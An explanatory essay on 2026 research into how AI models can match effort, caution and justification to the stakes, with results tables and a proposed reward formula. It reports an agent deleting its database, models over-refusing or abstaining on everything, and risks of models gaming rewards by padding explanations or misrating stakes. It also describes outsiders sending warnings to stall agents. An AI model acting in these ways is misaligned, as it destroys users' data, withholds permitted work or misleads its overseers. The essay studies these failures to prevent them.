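When the stakes are high, a model could abstain, but it could also reason for longer, try several solutions or hand the task to a stronger model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models already put more work into tasks where failure would do more damage.

They used 300 faults reported in real software projects and graded each by what a wrong fix would do. A spelling mistake in the documentation is low-consequence, a wrong result in one function is medium, and silent data corruption or a hole in security is high. Then they measured how long five reasoning models, all of them older ones, worked on the faults:

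| Model | Reasoning on high-consequence faults |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No relation to consequence |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.5% longer than on low-consequence faults |
| o4-mini | 31.4% longer than on low-consequence faults |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Hit its length limit on 99.3% of all faults |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hit its length limit on 54% of all faults |

Two of the models put in somewhat more work when the consequences were greater, but the correlation between length and consequence was weak, at 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.24 for o4-mini, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

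Suppose a company can afford to give a quarter of its tasks to an expensive system. Let w be the cost of failing a task, and Δ the amount by which the expensive system raises the chance of success. Upgrading the task reduces the expected loss by

w × Δ

If every upgrade costs the same, the company should upgrade the tasks for which weight times gain is largest. A database migration with a weight of 10 and a gain of 5 percentage points scores 0.5, while a documentation error with a weight of 1 and a gain of 30 points scores 0.3. The migration should get the upgrade, even though the expensive system is less likely to make a difference there.

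In practice nobody could predict Δ well before the work began. He, Wen and colleagues therefore ranked tasks by consequence alone, which a small language model estimated from the fault report. Of the 44 high-consequence faults, it rated 39 correctly and the other five as medium. They tested the ranking on recorded results from 16 software-repair systems, treating the four best as expensive and the four worst as cheap. Each method could upgrade 25 per cent of the tasks:

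| How the upgrades were chosen | Success on high-consequence faults | Success on all faults |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| By predicted difficulty | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| By predicted consequence | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| By predicted consequence × actual gain, known only in hindsight | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Ranking by consequence more than doubled success on the most serious faults with the same budget. Total success hardly changed, so success on less serious faults fell. The hindsight row suggests that a company able to predict Δ could keep most of the benefit and also fix many more faults.

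The expensive systems were also more capable, so this was partly a test of where to assign the best system. In a follow-up with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers varied only the number of attempts. Ranking faults by consequence cut the weighted loss by 18.6 per cent compared with ranking them by difficulty. A larger reasoning budget hadn't helped consistently, but eight attempts solved far more faults than one. A fault counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests, which assumes that someone can recognise the good attempt.

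### When difficulty is the better guide

The stakes are a poor guide to where to put extra effort when that effort helps most on hard problems. Even the best systems couldn't fix many of the hardest software faults, so switching to a stronger model for those was wasted. In mathematics, by contrast, the stronger model's advantage was largest on harder problems. He, Wen and colleagues then assigned made-up levels of harm to failures on the mathematics problems. Difficulty remained the better guide until the worst failures were somewhere between 10 and 30 times as bad as the mildest.

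Sometimes neither ranking helps. On a set of financial questions, the more expensive model did no better than the cheap one, so it hardly mattered which model answered which question. Ranking by consequence also fails when every task gets a high rating. A different AI judge put 55 per cent of the software faults in the top class, compared with 15 per cent for the original judge. With so many top-rated tasks, the ranking's advantage over random choice shrank, and on a second set of database faults it disappeared.

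More checking can also make answers worse. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, had a small model check its own answers. On common-sense questions, always checking lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 per cent, because the model abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. In mathematics, checking only the doubtful answers gave 76.3 per cent accuracy, slightly more than checking all of them, and overturned fewer right answers. Letting the model reason for longer at the start worked about as well and used 28 per cent less computation.

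A model needs some idea of whether it can solve a problem before it can decide how long to work on it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The first figure should match how often the model solves that question over many attempts, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. Combining the first figure with a rating of the stakes could help decide which tasks get more effort, though *CALIBER* didn't test that use.

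### Developers' rules, and how caution carries over

Developers also give their models written guidance on grave or irreversible actions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. For long tasks that Claude does alone, it advises special caution before anything destructive, since that is when a pause for human approval is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, asks for more care and clearer statements of uncertainty where a wrong answer could do serious harm, and tells agents to keep side effects small and easy to reverse.

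These rules fit the economics of irreversible choices well, but they leave the weighing to the model's judgement and set no confidence threshold. Publishing a rule also does not ensure that a model will follow it. The PocketOS agent, which ran on a Claude model, deleted its database three months after Anthropic published the constitution.

A model can learn how cautious to be from instructions in words as well as from numbers. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained one model on mathematics problems with five different instructions, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." The model earned more credit for saying that it didn't know when the instruction called for more care. On competition problems, the most careful instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while right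 answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

Giving credit for abstaining had a trap in it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model could learn to abstain on everything and then never stop. Once it abstains nearly every time, it almost never produces a right answer for training to reward. Arora and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the logarithms of two probabilities, that of succeeding and that of not making an error:

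(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

Here c, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so training still strongly pushes a model to try even if it never succeeds.

They also tested irreversible moves in Minesweeper, where uncovering one mine ends the game. A model trained only to win won 67.4 per cent of its games and hit a mine in 17.0 per cent. Its errors came mostly near the end, when gambling was the only way left to get any credit. A model that also got credit for stopping safely won 77.4 per cent of its games and hit a mine in 6.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that caution kept it in positions from which it could still win.

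Training of this kind carries over to new subjects, but unevenly. The model trained only on mathematics became better at declining unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other fields when its instructions were more careful. On a combined measure of declining those questions and answering the others, it scored 0.677 with the most careful instruction and 0.472 with a bolder one. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained on mathematics to state its confidence was about as well calibrated on factual questions as much larger models, although it answered far fewer of them correctly. But RLEC failed on SimpleQA-Verified, and Terven and colleagues got a weak result on a second set of questions. None of these studies trained an agent that changes real records. Arora and colleagues mention damaged databases as a reason for their research but didn't test on them.

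Other researchers are trying to make the level of caution adjustable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes a degree of risk aversion as an extra input, so an operator can set it each time they use the model. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards based on how many answers a user could accept at each of several error rates.

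### Rewarding a better justification

These methods train a model to answer, abstain or work harder. They don't train it to give better reasons when more is at stake. A scheme for that is only a proposal so far, though researchers have tested some of its parts:

| Part of the scheme | Nearest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the stakes | He, Wen and colleagues predicted consequence from fault reports, and McKenzie and colleagues' probes flagged high-stakes text | Whether such an estimate works as part of a training reward |
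| A target for acting | RLEC followed targets up to 95 per cent in mathematics | Targets worked out from real costs |
| A reward for reasons that survive checking | Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker one could check | Decisions that depend on outside records, such as a dose |
| A price on length | Dip and colleagues counted the computation that extra checks used | Training with a price on people's time |

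One way to combine them would be to add two terms to the reward for the decision itself:

reward = D + s × V − k × T

D is the reward for acting, asking or abstaining, as in RLEC. The stakes, s, are the harm a wrong decision would do. V is how much the justification lowers a checker's error rate, compared with seeing the decision alone. T is the checker's time, and k is its price per minute. A fuller version would treat missed errors and false alarms separately, since they seldom do equal harm.

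Suppose a model recommends digoxin doses, and out-of-date kidney results make 4 in 100 of them wrong. A pharmacist catches 50 per cent of these errors without seeing the date of each result and 80 per cent with it. Adding the date therefore reduces the rate of uncaught errors by 0.04 × 0.3, or 1.2 percentage points, and takes the pharmacist 30 seconds to read and check. The date is worth including if a wrong dose would do as much harm as losing more than 0.5/0.012, or about 42, minutes. The model should leave it out in a classroom exercise where a mistake wastes ten minutes, but put it first for a patient who will take the drug tonight. A paragraph about the dangers of digoxin would not reduce errors, so the model should leave it out however high the stakes.

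To measure V, the developers would have to know which decisions were wrong. They could use invented cases with planted mistakes, like those used to test loan officers. Some of the wrong decisions would need to come with persuasive reasons, or the model might learn only to win approval. RLEC also warns about dividing by the standard deviation. If two justifications take equally long to read and only one survives checking, the division would teach the model the same lesson at low stakes as at high.

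### Ways the training could go wrong

A model that gets more reward when the stakes are high may learn to pad its explanations. Penalizing word count wouldn't prevent this, because a short formula can take longer to check than a page of plain text. Training should instead penalize the time people need to check an explanation, and at least some of the measurements should come from people. An AI model can read 60 figures in a second, so if one does all the checking during training, the trained model may give a loan officer far too many figures to check.

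Tests have already shown the danger of blanket caution. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), one model rarely held back unnecessarily until it was instructed to put caution first, and then it did so in most test cases. Rewarding a model for avoiding errors can have the same effect, as Arora and colleagues found when ordinary training produced a model that always abstained. Developers should therefore train on pairs of cases in which only one case gives a good reason to stop, and penalize needless refusals. The penalty should reflect the harm the delay would cause, which for a patient in an emergency may be as great as the harm from a wrong dose.

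Users will also misstate the stakes. Someone who wants a better answer can write that a life depends on it, and someone tired of questions can say that a live database is only a test copy. When He, Wen and colleagues had AI models rate the same software faults, described first as part of a hobby project and then as part of a safety-critical industrial system, one model's average severity score rose from 22.9 to 64.7. They didn't test false descriptions, but users could easily mislead a rater that accepts every description as true.

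A reasonable rule would let users raise the level of care just by asking, though the work would take longer, but lower it only when something besides their word supports the lower rating. For the database, that could be a record from the hosting company showing that no customer uses it. Requests from outsiders to raise the level need a limit, because outsiders could use them to stop legitimate work. For example, a stranger could email an agent a warning that paying an invoice would be dangerous. In a very small test in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, models tended to hold back more after an explicit warning than after a plain statement of the same facts, though the effect didn't appear consistently elsewhere.

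A model that rates the stakes of its own decisions may learn to misjudge them. Training will push the ratings down if low ratings let the model act sooner, and up if high ratings bring larger rewards. A separate program that the training can't change should estimate the stakes instead, and people should occasionally compare its estimates with the harm that mistakes actually cause.
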